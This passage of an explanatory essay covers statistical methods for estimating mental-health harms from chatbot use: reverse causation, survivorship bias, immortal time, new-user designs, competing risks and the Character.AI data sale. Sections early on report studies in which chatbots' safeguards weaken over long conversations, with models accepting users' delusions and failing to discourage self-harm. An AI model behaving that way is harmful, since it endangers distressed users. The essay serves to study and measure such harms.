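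The trial measured outcomes with questionnaires, so it gives no rate for suicide attempts or psychotic episodes. Even if it had recorded them, 981 people over four weeks is only about 75 person-years. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the overall changes could reflect holidays or the season. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy voice users of the ordinary ChatGPT service for up to three months. Emotional cues, a sign of attachment, stayed level or declined for most users but rose in a small group. This result doesn't support the idea that every heavy user gets steadily worse. However, the participants were already among the heaviest users when the study began, so the data would miss any earlier increase.

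### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

Heavy use could be more dangerous per hour if chatbots behave worse late in a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that this can happen, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

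Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The failure rate per conversation depends on whether that figure counts whole conversations or single replies. If 95% of conversations go well from beginning to end, one in twenty of these hard cases fails. If each reply has a 95% chance of success and failures are independent, a 50-reply conversation has a 92% chance of containing at least one failure.

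Outside researchers have tested the effect of length more directly. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) wrote a 116-turn conversation between ChatGPT and an invented user called Lee, who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five models the same test messages after none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it. The messages included plans to stop psychiatric medication and to cut off family. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for dangerous behaviour, such as accepting the delusion.

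GPT-4o's average danger score rose from 0.8 with no conversation history to 1.5 with half of it and 2.1 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also got significantly worse. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored about 1.7 with no history and didn't change significantly. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely as the history grew, because they treated it as evidence that Lee was unwell. A short test would therefore have underestimated how dangerous GPT-4o was in long conversations and overestimated the danger of the two safest models.

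The conversation became more delusional as it got longer, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. A model that responded badly at turn 116 might have responded just as badly to an equally extreme conversation of ten turns. The study also used one conversation and, with few exceptions, one reply per model for each combination of message and history. The raters knew how much history each model had received.

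In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed short excerpts from real chatbot conversations to newer models, with and without the preceding messages. The conversations came from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm from chatbots. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the excerpt alone and 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added.

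They also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content by controlling for how often the chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the conversation. Length itself still seemed to matter, but only for some kinds of bad reply. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that claimed or encouraged a personal relationship by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively helping someone to cause harm.

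Only excerpts from long conversations can have 350 earlier messages, while the comparison without extra messages also includes excerpts from short ones. Some of the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may therefore be due to the kind of people who have very long conversations. The scoring is also uncertain because the AI model that judged the replies had been about 78% accurate against human labels.

Both studies sent messages to the models through a programming interface. Most people use an app, where the company's instructions and the chatbot's memory of earlier chats can change the replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the interface with the apps in 56 conversations of 20 turns, and notes that researchers almost never test the apps. Moore and colleagues think their results may underestimate the problem in some real products for this reason.

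Even if we take the DelusionEval figures at face value, weakening safeguards would explain only a small part of a steep rise in harm with use. An increase in the failure rate from 30.0% to 41.1% makes each reply about 1.4 times as likely to fail. Someone who sends ten times as many suicidal messages receives ten times as many replies that could fail, even if the chatbot never gets worse. In the invented example, heavy users have 30 times the light users' hours and 40 times their harm rate, so a decline of this size could account for the part of the difference that hours don't explain. It couldn't account for a fortyfold difference between people with similar hours, which would have to come from something else, such as lost sleep or differences between the people themselves.

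### When distress drives the use

People may chat for hours because they are already unwell. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which makes frequent or long chatbot use more likely. Epidemiologists call this pattern *reverse causation*, meaning that the supposed effect (being unwell) produces the supposed cause (heavy use).

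The MIT and OpenAI studies show how misleading such selection can be. On the ordinary ChatGPT service, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, there was no clear sign that voice users expressed more emotion. The difference on the ordinary service apparently arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice, rather than because voice made them emotional. People who want emotional conversations may also choose long sessions.

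There is only weak direct evidence in the trial of reverse causation, in which isolation leads people to spend more hours with the chatbot. Participants who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more, but the correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. Starting differences in social life therefore explain little of the association between hours and later isolation. However, adjusting for these differences doesn't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup or a bout of depression in week two, that could increase both chatbot use and loneliness by week four.

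Adjusting for weekly measurements of distress can hide part of the harm from chatbot use, because distress may be both a cause and an effect of use. Dohnány and colleagues propose such a loop, in which the chatbot's replies reinforce a user's troubling beliefs and the user then brings those beliefs back to the chatbot. If long sessions in week 1 cause distress in week 2, and the distress leads to a suicide attempt in week 3, holding distress constant removes part of the sessions' effect from the estimate. Without the adjustment, though, the estimate remains biased by reverse causation, since distress may also lead people to use the chatbot more.

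Marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins developed, adjust for earlier distress and earlier use by weighting the data. Researchers use that history to estimate how likely each person was to use the chatbot as much as they did in a given week, then weight that user-week by one divided by that probability. A week of heavy use gets a large weight if people with a similar history rarely use the chatbot that much.

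In the invented example below, half of the people who were distressed last week use the chatbot heavily this week, compared with a tenth of those who were calm. Heavy use doubles the risk in both groups.

| Last week | This week | User-weeks | Cases | Weight | Weighted user-weeks | Weighted cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed | Heavy | 0.5 million | 200 | 2 | 1 million | 400 |
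| Distressed | Light | 0.5 million | 100 | 2 | 1 million | 200 |
| Calm | Heavy | 0.9 million | 18 | 10 | 9 million | 180 |
| Calm | Light | 8.1 million | 81 | 1.11 | 9 million | 90 |

Without weights, heavy users have 15.6 cases per 100,000 user-weeks and light users have 2.1, so heavy use looks more than seven times as dangerous. After weighting, a tenth of the user-weeks in each group come from distressed people. The rates are then 5.8 for heavy users and 2.9 for light users, which matches the true doubling.

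For a single week, standardising by distress would give the same answer as weighting. Weighting has an advantage over several weeks, when researchers multiply each person's weekly weights together and then regress harm on the whole history of use. Distress affects the weights but isn't in the regression, so the estimate still includes harm that earlier use caused through later distress.

The method works only if researchers have measured everything important that affects both use and harm. Chat logs usually record a lost job or a week without sleep only if the user mentions it, and heavy users have more chances to mention it. Short weekly questionnaires, like those in the trial, would record such events better. The data must also include both light and heavy users in every state of distress. If everyone in a manic episode chats all night, researchers can't use weighting to estimate what would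 have happened to them with less use.

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Companies can't ethically assign people to chat for six hours a day, but they could randomise something that shortens sessions. OpenAI already shows teenagers reminders to take a break. According to Geo News, users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

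A company could show extra reminders to a random half of its users. If this cut both their hours and their harm rate by 10%, the company would need about 1,500 cases in the other half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in harm rates. At C's rate of 2.3 per 100,000 user-weeks, that takes about 65 million user-weeks in each half. A service as large as ChatGPT could reach that in a week with a fraction of its users, although harms that build up over months would need a longer trial. Finding out which of those 130 million people came to harm would be harder than enrolling enough users.

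## Who is missing from a snapshot of active users

A count of current users leaves out everyone who has stopped using the chatbot, and adjusting for hours of use doesn't correct this omission. The count understates the risk of joining the service if people who come to harm leave sooner than others, and overstates it if they stay longer.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Every week 10,000 people join a service, and 1% of them (100 people) come to harm. The other 9,900 stay for 50 weeks, so the service has 495,000 such users at any time. The table gives three possibilities for the 100 who are harmed.

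| What happens to the 100 | Weeks on the service | Harmed users in a weekly snapshot | All users in the snapshot | Share harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They come to harm in week 4 and leave at once | 4 | 100 | 495,400 | 0.02% |
| They come to harm on joining and stay as long as everyone else | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1% |
| They become dependent on joining, which keeps them there | 200 | 20,000 | 515,000 | 3.9% |

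The risk per joiner is 1% in every row, but the snapshot share in the last row is about 190 times the share in the first. The share matches the risk only in the middle row, where harmed users stay exactly as long as other users and show signs of harm every week.

The 0.02% is correct as a weekly figure, and over a stay of 50 weeks it adds up to about 1%, but calculating that total requires knowing how long people stay. The same is true of OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. Assuming typical users stay for 50 weeks and attached users show signs throughout their stay, the 0.15% corresponds to about 0.04% of all people who join if attached users stay for 200 weeks, and 0.75% if they leave after ten.

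### How the people who stay differ from the people who join

*Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only those who remain. In the first row of the table, a survey of everyone still on the service at the end of the week would find nobody the chatbot had harmed. Ray (2003), in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, compares this mistake to judging an operation by patients who survived it and then entered the study.

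The 3.9% in the last row comes from *length-biased sampling*, which applies to users as well as to episodes of illness. A user who stays for 200 weeks is 50 times as likely to be in a given week's snapshot as one who stays for four. Ray gives an example in which 10,000 people start a new drug each year and half of them stop within the year. A study that begins in the fifth year and accepts all current users gets 25,000 people who keep taking the drug and only 5,000 who soon stop, although the two types are equally common among new users.

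People who persist may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the product. Ray cites trials in which patients who reliably took their placebo had a 30–60% lower risk of dying from cardiovascular disease than patients who didn't. People who keep using a chatbot might be more contented than those who leave, or lonelier.

The users most likely to come to harm may do so early and then leave, which epidemiologists call *depletion of susceptibles*. Suppose 2% of new users are very vulnerable, with a 10% chance of harm each week, while everyone else has a 0.01% chance, and anyone who comes to harm leaves. The hazard among remaining users falls from 0.21% a week at the start to 0.023% after 26 weeks, although no individual's risk has changed.

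A snapshot of active users can distort comparisons between old and new products. Newer contraceptive pills appeared to cause more blood clots than older ones. One possible reason Ray mentions is that the risk is highest soon after starting, and women on the newer pills had started more recently. A newly launched chatbot could look worse than an established rival in the same way.

The last two biases arise when a study begins after people have already joined. Suppose a study of the service in the first row of the table enrols everyone who is active on 1 January and follows them for ten weeks. Of the 495,400 people enrolled, 400 come to harm, or 0.08%. All 400 joined within the four weeks before enrolment. Anyone who joined earlier and came to harm had left before the study could enrol them. Statisticians call this late entry into observation *left truncation*, because the early part of each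 person's history is missing.

Counting each person's time from the day they joined makes the estimate worse. The enrolled users had already accumulated 12.1 million user-weeks on the service before the study, and they add 4.5 million during it. None of them could have become a case in those earlier weeks, because the people who did had left. The earlier weeks are therefore *immortal time*, which is time that a study counts as time at risk although nobody in the study could have become a case during it. Including it cuts the rate from 8.9 to 2.4 cases per 100,000 user-weeks, while the true rate for the service is 20. Even 8.9 is too low because the study enrolls nobody who joined after 1 January and so observes few people in their fourth week.

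Immortal time can also enter when researchers group people by something that happens later. If they compared "long-term users" with "short-term users" on this service, they would find no harm in the first group and conclude that persistence protects people. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how much this matters in a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The *hazard ratio*, the hazard with treatment divided by the hazard without it, was 0.56 in an analysis with immortal time. When the researchers designed the analysis like a randomised trial, the ratio was 1.12, with a confidence interval that included 1, the value for no effect.

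### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known case in which studying existing users misled researchers is hormone therapy after menopause. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues followed 59,337 American nurses for up to 16 years in *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*. Many women in such studies had already been taking hormones for some time when follow-up began. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 pooled analysis estimated that users of combined hormones had 0.66 times the heart disease risk of non-users.

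The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports 39 cases of the disease per 10,000 person-years with hormones and 33 with the placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54). It was highest in the first year, at 1.81, stayed between 1.25 and 1.45 in years two through five, and fell to 0.70 from the sixth year on.

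A study of women who have already taken hormones for several years misses the early period of use, when risk is highest. Ray uses hypothetical figures to show that this omission alone could reverse the result. Suppose non-users have 4 cases per 1,000 person-years, while hormone users have 10 in their first year and 2 in later years. Among 4,000 new users who start at different times over four years, the rate is 5.2, which is higher than for non-users. Adding 10,000 women who started more than a year before the study lowers the rate to 2.6, so the treatment appears to prevent a third of cases.

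It is less clear how much of the real gap this explains. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study alongside its trial. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005) analysed data from 53,054 women in that study. After they adjusted for age, the hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39–48% lower than the trial's. Once they also accounted for time since starting hormones and for other differences between the women, the two sets of results were rather similar, though some gap remained for stroke.

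Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (interval 0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement with the trial.

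Women who chose hormones were also healthier to begin with. According to *Getting It Right*, they were generally leaner, better educated and less likely to smoke, and Ray thought this probably accounted for much of the gap. Depletion of susceptibles may not fully explain why the hazard ratio fell below 1 in long-term users, according to *Point*. Including existing users was probably a large part of the problem, but these studies don't cleanly separate its effect from the effect of who chose the treatment.

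*Point* also argues that the heart disease result was unusual. The same kind of study got the direction of the effect right for breast cancer and blood clots, where the hazard ratio did not switch from above 1 to below 1 over time. The estimated size of the effect could still be far off, as the figures from Prentice and colleagues show. Nobody has published the hazard for chatbot users by time since joining, so there is no way to tell whether heart disease or the other two conditions are the better guide.

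### Following people from their first session

The remedy is a *new-user design*, which follows people from the moment they start. Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024), in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, set out the version for drugs. For a chatbot it would work like this:

1. Enrol everyone whose first session falls in a set period, such as the first three months of 2027, including people who try the chatbot once and never return. Exclude anyone who used it in the previous year, say, under another account.
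2. Ask about mood, sleep and past illness just before the first session. Later answers may already reflect the chatbot's influence, and adjusting for them could remove part of the harm from the estimate.
3. Start each person's clock at the first session, and calculate the hazard for each week since then.
4. Keep people in the denominator after they close their accounts, and try to find out what happened to them. Those whom researchers can't trace need separate treatment, because their outcomes are unknown.
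5. If the study includes existing users, count their time only from the date observation begins. Someone who enrols 30 weeks after joining enters the data in week 31 and adds nothing to weeks 1 to 30.

Steps 3 and 5 would correct the estimate from the ten-week study that began on 1 January. The study observed 40,000 people in their fourth week of use, and 400 of them came to harm that week, so the hazard in week 4 was 1%. The hazard in every other week was zero, so the estimated risk over 50 weeks is 1%, which is correct. Ten weeks of data are enough because the study observes different people at every stage of membership. The correction depends on observing some people in their fourth week, so if the study had enrolled only people who had been on the service for at least a month, no adjustment would have recovered the missing cases.

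Ray's main practical objection to new-user studies of drugs is that they require day-by-day records of who took what. A chatbot company already has similar records of who used its own service, for as long as it keeps them. It would have more difficulty recognising people who return under a new account and finding out about its users' use of other chatbots.

New-user studies are also smaller and slower than studies of all users. They need at least three years to measure the effects of three years of use, and by then the company will have replaced the model several times. For this reason, *Point* argues against restricting research to new users. Its example is a cancer registry that estimates 20-year survival from four years of data by combining patients at different points after surgery. The estimate reflects recent medical care rather than care from 20 years ago.

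The same approach suits a product that changes as fast as a chatbot, but people now in their second year of use spent their first with older models. If the most vulnerable users left because of those models, the later part of the combined curve will be too low for someone who joins today.

### Chats and accounts that disappear

Even a study that follows people from the day they join loses those whose records are deleted. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 joiners come to harm, and half of them delete their chats, perhaps out of shame, compared with 10% of everyone else. Researchers who use only the surviving records find 500 cases among 89,600 people, or 0.56% instead of 1%. If the company keeps a record that the other 10,400 accounts existed, the researchers know how many people are missing, but the true risk could be anything from 0.5%, if none of those people came to harm, to 10.9%, if all of them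 did.

Temporary chats, which a service doesn't save to the user's history, can hide both signs of harm and hours of use. Someone who spends two hours a week discussing recipes in saved chats and ten hours discussing suicide in temporary ones would look like a light user with no problems. If that person were later hospitalized, the study would wrongly count the case among light users.

Retention limits remove the oldest records first, and researchers need those records to date the start of a slow-building harm. If a company deleted records after 90 days, for example, researchers who began investigating after a hospital admission in December would have nothing from before September. A limit also makes every long-standing user a late entrant, because the company no longer has the conversations from their first weeks, though it may still know when they joined.

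When a user dies, relatives or the company may close the account, and a study that excludes closed accounts will miss the death, the most serious outcome. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The case settled in October 2026. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that it is still an open question whether the boy's chats remain in the company's dataset.

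### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that same month, and its records are now part of a sale. They cover more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, and contain internal risk scores for users the company flagged (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). A Justice Department filing puts monthly users at 12 million worldwide (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Even if all of those users had US accounts, a snapshot of one month would miss at least 9 million US accounts.

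The company announced the winning bidder on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC will run the platform and receive user information so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. The company promises that "No accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, will be transferred". The sale still needs the court's approval. A hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and completion is expected around the end of the month.

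If the sale goes through on these terms, the buyer won't be able to calculate a harm rate for minors from the records it receives. Its rate for the whole service could be wrong too. Suppose 5 in 1,000 minors and 1 in 1,000 adults had come to harm (invented figures). Minors would account for about 10,500 of the 29,400 US cases. Without those accounts, the buyer would calculate a rate of 1 in 1,000, when the true rate was 1.4 in 1,000.

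Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, so new data can't replace these records. The old logs are the main evidence of how minors used such chats on the platform. The company's announcement includes no plan for the data that doesn't go to the buyer. It also leaves unclear which chats count as a minor's. Someone who joined at 16 and is now 19 presumably has an adult account, so their chats from before they turned 18 may go to the buyer.

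### Weighing privacy against retention

The case for keeping these chats from a buyer is strong. Hong describes young people telling "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. One chatbot, quoted in the Justice Department filing, assured a user that it wouldn't share anything without permission. The company's first proposed agreement with Smirks and Pangs put no limits on how the buyer could use or resell the data. Forty-two attorneys general objected and asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive information. A court-appointed monitor is reviewing the proposed sale, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

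The conflict is clearest in the risk scores. Researchers could use them to find possible cases, but they are also a list of people in distress, which any company that keeps it for research may one day have to sell to pay its creditors.

Deleting the chats wouldn't fully protect the users, though. Jones points out that models trained on the conversations may retain personal information, which people can sometimes recover. A company that deleted the chats but sold the models could therefore destroy the evidence needed to estimate a harm rate without removing all of the privacy risk.

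One alternative is to attach conditions to a sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the buyers of its customers' DNA data agreed to new limits on its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). Such limits protect people only if someone enforces them after the sale.

A better answer is to keep much less data. Once a classifier has processed the chats, researchers can calculate a basic harm rate without the text, using only the week each person joined, their age band, their hours of use each week, the week of any first flag and the week they left. An independent body could hold these records without names, so that they would not be among the company's assets in a bankruptcy. The records would still be sensitive, since a detailed history of use can identify someone, and linking them to hospital records would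 require consent and a separate key.

For minors on Character.AI, an independent researcher could produce counts by age band and week since joining before the chats are destroyed. The counts would identify almost nobody if they left out very small groups. But destroying the chats would make the classifier's errors permanent, because nobody could then check its flags against the conversations or run a better classifier on them. The researcher would therefore have to measure its false alarms and missed cases before the chats are destroyed.

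## Following users over time: censoring and competing events

Researchers who enrol people at their first session still have to decide how to handle those who leave. Over a year, a few people will be harmed, many will lose interest, and some will still be using the chatbot when the study ends. Different ways of handling these outcomes can produce very different risk estimates from the same data.

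*Censoring* occurs when observation ends before anyone knows whether the person would become a case. A *competing event* prevents the harm from occurring, or from occurring as defined. For example, a fatal heart attack is a competing event for suicide. Quitting a chatbot could be either, and the choice depends on what the researchers want to know, according to *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018). Quitting is censoring if they want the risk if everyone kept using the chatbot for a year, and a competing event if they want the share of people who join and then come to harm while using it.

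| How follow-up ends | Risk if people kept using it | Risk per person who joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Case | Case |
| Quitting | Censoring | Competing event |
| Switching to another chatbot | Censoring | Competing event |
| Ban by the company | Censoring | Competing event |
| Death from another cause | Competing event | Competing event |
| End of the study | Censoring | Censoring |

Suppose someone quits in March. Nobody knows what would have happened in April if they had stayed, so for the middle column their data stop in March. For the right-hand column no data are missing, because someone who has left can't come to harm while using the chatbot. The same applies to users who switch or are banned. The end of the study always counts as censoring, since people who joined late have fewer months of data.

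Researchers could also censor deaths from other causes, but they would then estimate the risk in a world where nobody dies of anything else. Young and colleagues argue that this risk is poorly defined unless someone can say how those deaths would be prevented. The middle column has a milder version of this problem. A company could keep people using its chatbot by improving the answers or by sending late-night notifications, and the risk might differ between the two.

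Few users announce that they are quitting, so a study needs a rule for deciding when someone has left, such as 60 days without a message. With that rule, the analysis should end at least 60 days before the data end. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether a user who last wrote three weeks before the data end has left.

### Calculating risk when people leave

In the formulas below, *n*ᵢ is the number of people still using the chatbot and unharmed at the start of month *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the number who come to harm during that month.

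- The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* of risk is 1 − Π(1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), where Π means multiplying over all months so far. It is one minus the chance of getting through every month unharmed.
- The *cause-specific hazard* of harm, *h*₁(*t*), is the limit of P(harm between *t* and *t* + Δ, given still using and unharmed at *t*) / Δ as Δ shrinks to zero. It is the current danger to someone who is still using the chatbot, and *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ estimates it for one month. Quitting has its own hazard, *h*₂(*t*).
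- The *cumulative incidence function* is *F*₁(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *h*₁(*s*) *S*(*s*) d*s*, where *S*(*s*) is the chance of still being an unharmed user at time *s*. It is the share of joiners who have come to harm while using the chatbot by time *t*.
- The *Aalen–Johansen estimator* calculates that share from data as Σ *Ŝ*ᵢ₋₁ × *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, where *Ŝ*ᵢ₋₁ is the estimated share of joiners who are still unharmed users after the previous month. It adds up each month's danger multiplied by the share of people left to face it.

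The Kaplan–Meier method gave a risk of 67% for the five users in the first worked example. Another invented study has 1,000 joiners and two months of data. People who quit do so at the end of the month.

| Month | Users at start | Harmed | Quit | Data end because they joined late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 190 | 300 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 95 | 400 |

Dividing 15 cases by 1,000 joiners gives 1.5%, which is too low because 300 people who were still using the chatbot could not be recorded as cases in month 2. Kaplan–Meier, with quitting treated as censoring, gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, which is the risk if nobody quit. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is 1% for the first month plus 0.8 × 1% for the second, since 80% of joiners were still unharmed users after the first month. The total, 1.8%, is the risk per person who joins.

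The gap can be larger in real data. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, followed 16,237 patients for five years after they entered hospital with heart failure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of cardiovascular death was 43.0%, while the cumulative incidence was 36.8%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was higher because it treated patients who died of other causes as if they could still die of cardiovascular causes.

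Patients in drug trials often stop treatment early, which is the closest equivalent to users quitting a chatbot. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, compared the methods on 186 types of side effect from 17 trials. They counted stopping treatment as a competing event if it also ended the recording of side effects. On average, Kaplan–Meier gave risks about 1.2 times as high as Aalen–Johansen. In a summary of the project, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report that Kaplan–Meier overstated some risks by a factor of five, while simple proportions understated some by a factor of three.

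These comparisons treat the Aalen–Johansen estimate as correct, which is reasonable for the risk among people who start a treatment. They don't show that Kaplan–Meier is wrong for estimating what the risk would be if everyone continued the treatment.

### How keeping users longer increases harm

When both hazards are constant, the cumulative incidence has a simple formula, which Stegherr and colleagues also use:

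*F*₁(*t*) = *h*₁ / (*h*₁ + *h*₂) × (1 − e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂)*t*))

Suppose the monthly hazard of harm is 0.001 and the monthly hazard of quitting is 0.10 (both invented). Over 12 months, treating quitting as censoring gives a risk of 1 − e^(−0.012), or 1.19%. The cumulative incidence formula gives 0.0099 × 0.702, or 0.70%. Now suppose a redesign cuts the hazard of quitting to 0.02 and leaves the hazard of harm unchanged.

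| | Quitting hazard 0.10 | Quitting hazard 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard of harm per month | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Risk over 12 months if nobody quit | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| Average months of use in the first year | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Joiners harmed while using it within 12 months | 0.70% | 1.06% |
| Joiners harmed while using it within 5 years | 0.99% | 3.4% |

The redesign harms about 370 more people in the first year for every 100,000 who join. Even at the same hazard, a product that retains users longer harms more of those who join, because they are exposed to it for more months. The difference grows with time, and after five years the redesign has harmed more than three times as many joiners as the original.

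A company that published only cases per user-month, or only the Kaplan–Meier risk, would report the same figure before and after the redesign. To show the change, it would have to publish the cumulative incidence among joiners, or at least the quitting rate alongside the hazard.

People who stay longer may also benefit more from the chatbot, so the extra harm alone doesn't show that the redesign was a mistake. The calculation also assumes that users who quit are no longer at risk.

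Real hazards are rarely constant, but assuming that they are may cause little error. Stegherr and colleagues found hardly any error from this assumption in their trials, as long as the calculation included competing events. When it left them out, the estimated risks were on average twice as high as they should have been. Chatbot hazards could change more sharply than those in drug trials, particularly in the first weeks. If they do, the Aalen–Johansen estimator would be safer.

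### The Fine–Gray model

Researchers often want to compare two groups while adjusting for age, past illness and so on. They can do this with a regression on the cause-specific hazard, in which quitting counts as censoring. In 1999, Jason Fine and Robert Gray published an alternative that models the cumulative incidence more directly. Their model uses the *subdistribution hazard*:

λ(*t*) = −d log(1 − *F*₁(*t*)) / d*t*

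This is the rate of new cases among everyone who hasn't yet become a case, including people who have already quit. Those people stay in the denominator although they can no longer come to harm as defined. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, show that the two hazards differ by a simple factor:

λ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) × *h*₁(*t*)

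Here *r*(*t*) is the share of people in the denominator who haven't quit. In the retention example, it falls from 1 to 0.30 after 12 months with the higher quitting rate and to 0.79 with the lower one. The subdistribution hazards at that point are 0.0003 and 0.0008, although the hazard for people still using either version is 0.001. A Fine–Gray model fitted to the whole year would give a hazard ratio of about 1.5 between the two versions, while a cause-specific model would give 1.

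Both ratios are useful if readers know what they mean. The 1 means a month of use is equally dangerous on either version, and the 1.5 means about one and a half times as many people who join the stickier version are harmed. The usual advice makes the same distinction. Austin and colleagues quote a 2009 article by Lau, Cole and Gange, which recommends cause-specific hazards for studying causes and the Fine–Gray model for predicting a person's risk.

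Confusing the subdistribution hazard with the cause-specific hazard can make a harmful factor look protective. Among the heart failure patients, those with cancer had a subdistribution hazard of cardiac death 0.82 times that of other patients. Their cause-specific hazard was 0.96 times as high, which was not significantly different. The subdistribution hazard was lower because cancer raised the hazard of death from other causes by 85%, so fewer of these patients lived long enough to die of heart disease.

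The statistician Paul Allison deliberately reproduced this effect in Statistical Horizons' *for causal analysis of competing risks*. He simulated 10,000 people who could have event A or event B, with one factor that affected only A and another that affected only B. The cause-specific model correctly showed almost no effect of the second factor on A. In the Fine–Gray model, the second factor appeared to cut the hazard of A by about 19% for each standard deviation. A chatbot feature that only irritated users enough to make them leave could likewise appear to prevent psychosis in a Fine–Gray analysis.

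Allison then added an unmeasured factor that raised the risk of both events. Both models gave biased estimates, and the Fine–Gray estimates were mostly more biased. One of his readers pointed out that separate Fine–Gray models for each type of event can predict probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

Defenders can reply that Fine and Gray never offered the model as a way to find causes, and Allison accepts this. A more basic complaint, made in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026), is that the subdistribution hazard has no direct clinical meaning as a rate for any identifiable group of patients. Researchers can also calculate cumulative incidence from the cause-specific hazards of harm and quitting, so they don't need the Fine–Gray model to predict how many joiners will come to harm. For most chatbot studies, reporting those two hazards and the cumulative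 incidence would be clearer.

Cause-specific hazards don't cleanly measure causal effects either. Young and colleagues warn that hazard ratios of any kind can mislead, even in a randomised trial, because susceptible people may be depleted faster in one group, leaving those still at risk less vulnerable than in the other. They consider differences in risk better measures of causal effect. In a randomised trial with no loss to follow-up, the effect of a redesign on joiners is the difference between the two groups in the share harmed by month 12. That effect includes any harm the redesign causes or prevents by changing how long people stay.

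The choice of model sometimes makes no difference. In a heart trial analysed in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, both methods gave a ratio of 0.87. Austin and colleagues suggest taking serious care once more than 10% of people have a competing event. Quitting is a competing event for chatbot users, and at a hazard of 0.10 a month, about 70% of new users would quit within a year.

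### When people leave because of the harm

Kaplan–Meier estimates the risk users would face if everyone kept using the chatbot. The estimate is valid only if people who leave would have had the same future risk as those who stay, a condition called *non-informative* censoring. This usually holds for users who are censored because the study ended, but it may not hold for those who quit. Users who are becoming paranoid might delete the app because they think it is spying on them, and the estimate would then be too low.

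*Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* can correct for this if researchers know enough about the people who left. They work like the weights in marginal structural models, except that the probability is each person's chance of remaining under observation. Over several months, the weight is

*W*(*t*) = Π 1 / P(still followed in month *k*, given history before month *k*)

where Π multiplies over the months up to *t*. Someone who had a 40% chance of staying counts as 2.5 people, representing themselves and 1.5 similar people who left.

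In an invented example, 100,000 people join a service and nobody comes to harm in the first month. A questionnaire at the end of the month identifies 10,000 as distressed. Most of them leave before the second month.

| After month 1 | Joined | Stayed | Harmed in month 2 | Weight | Weighted cases |
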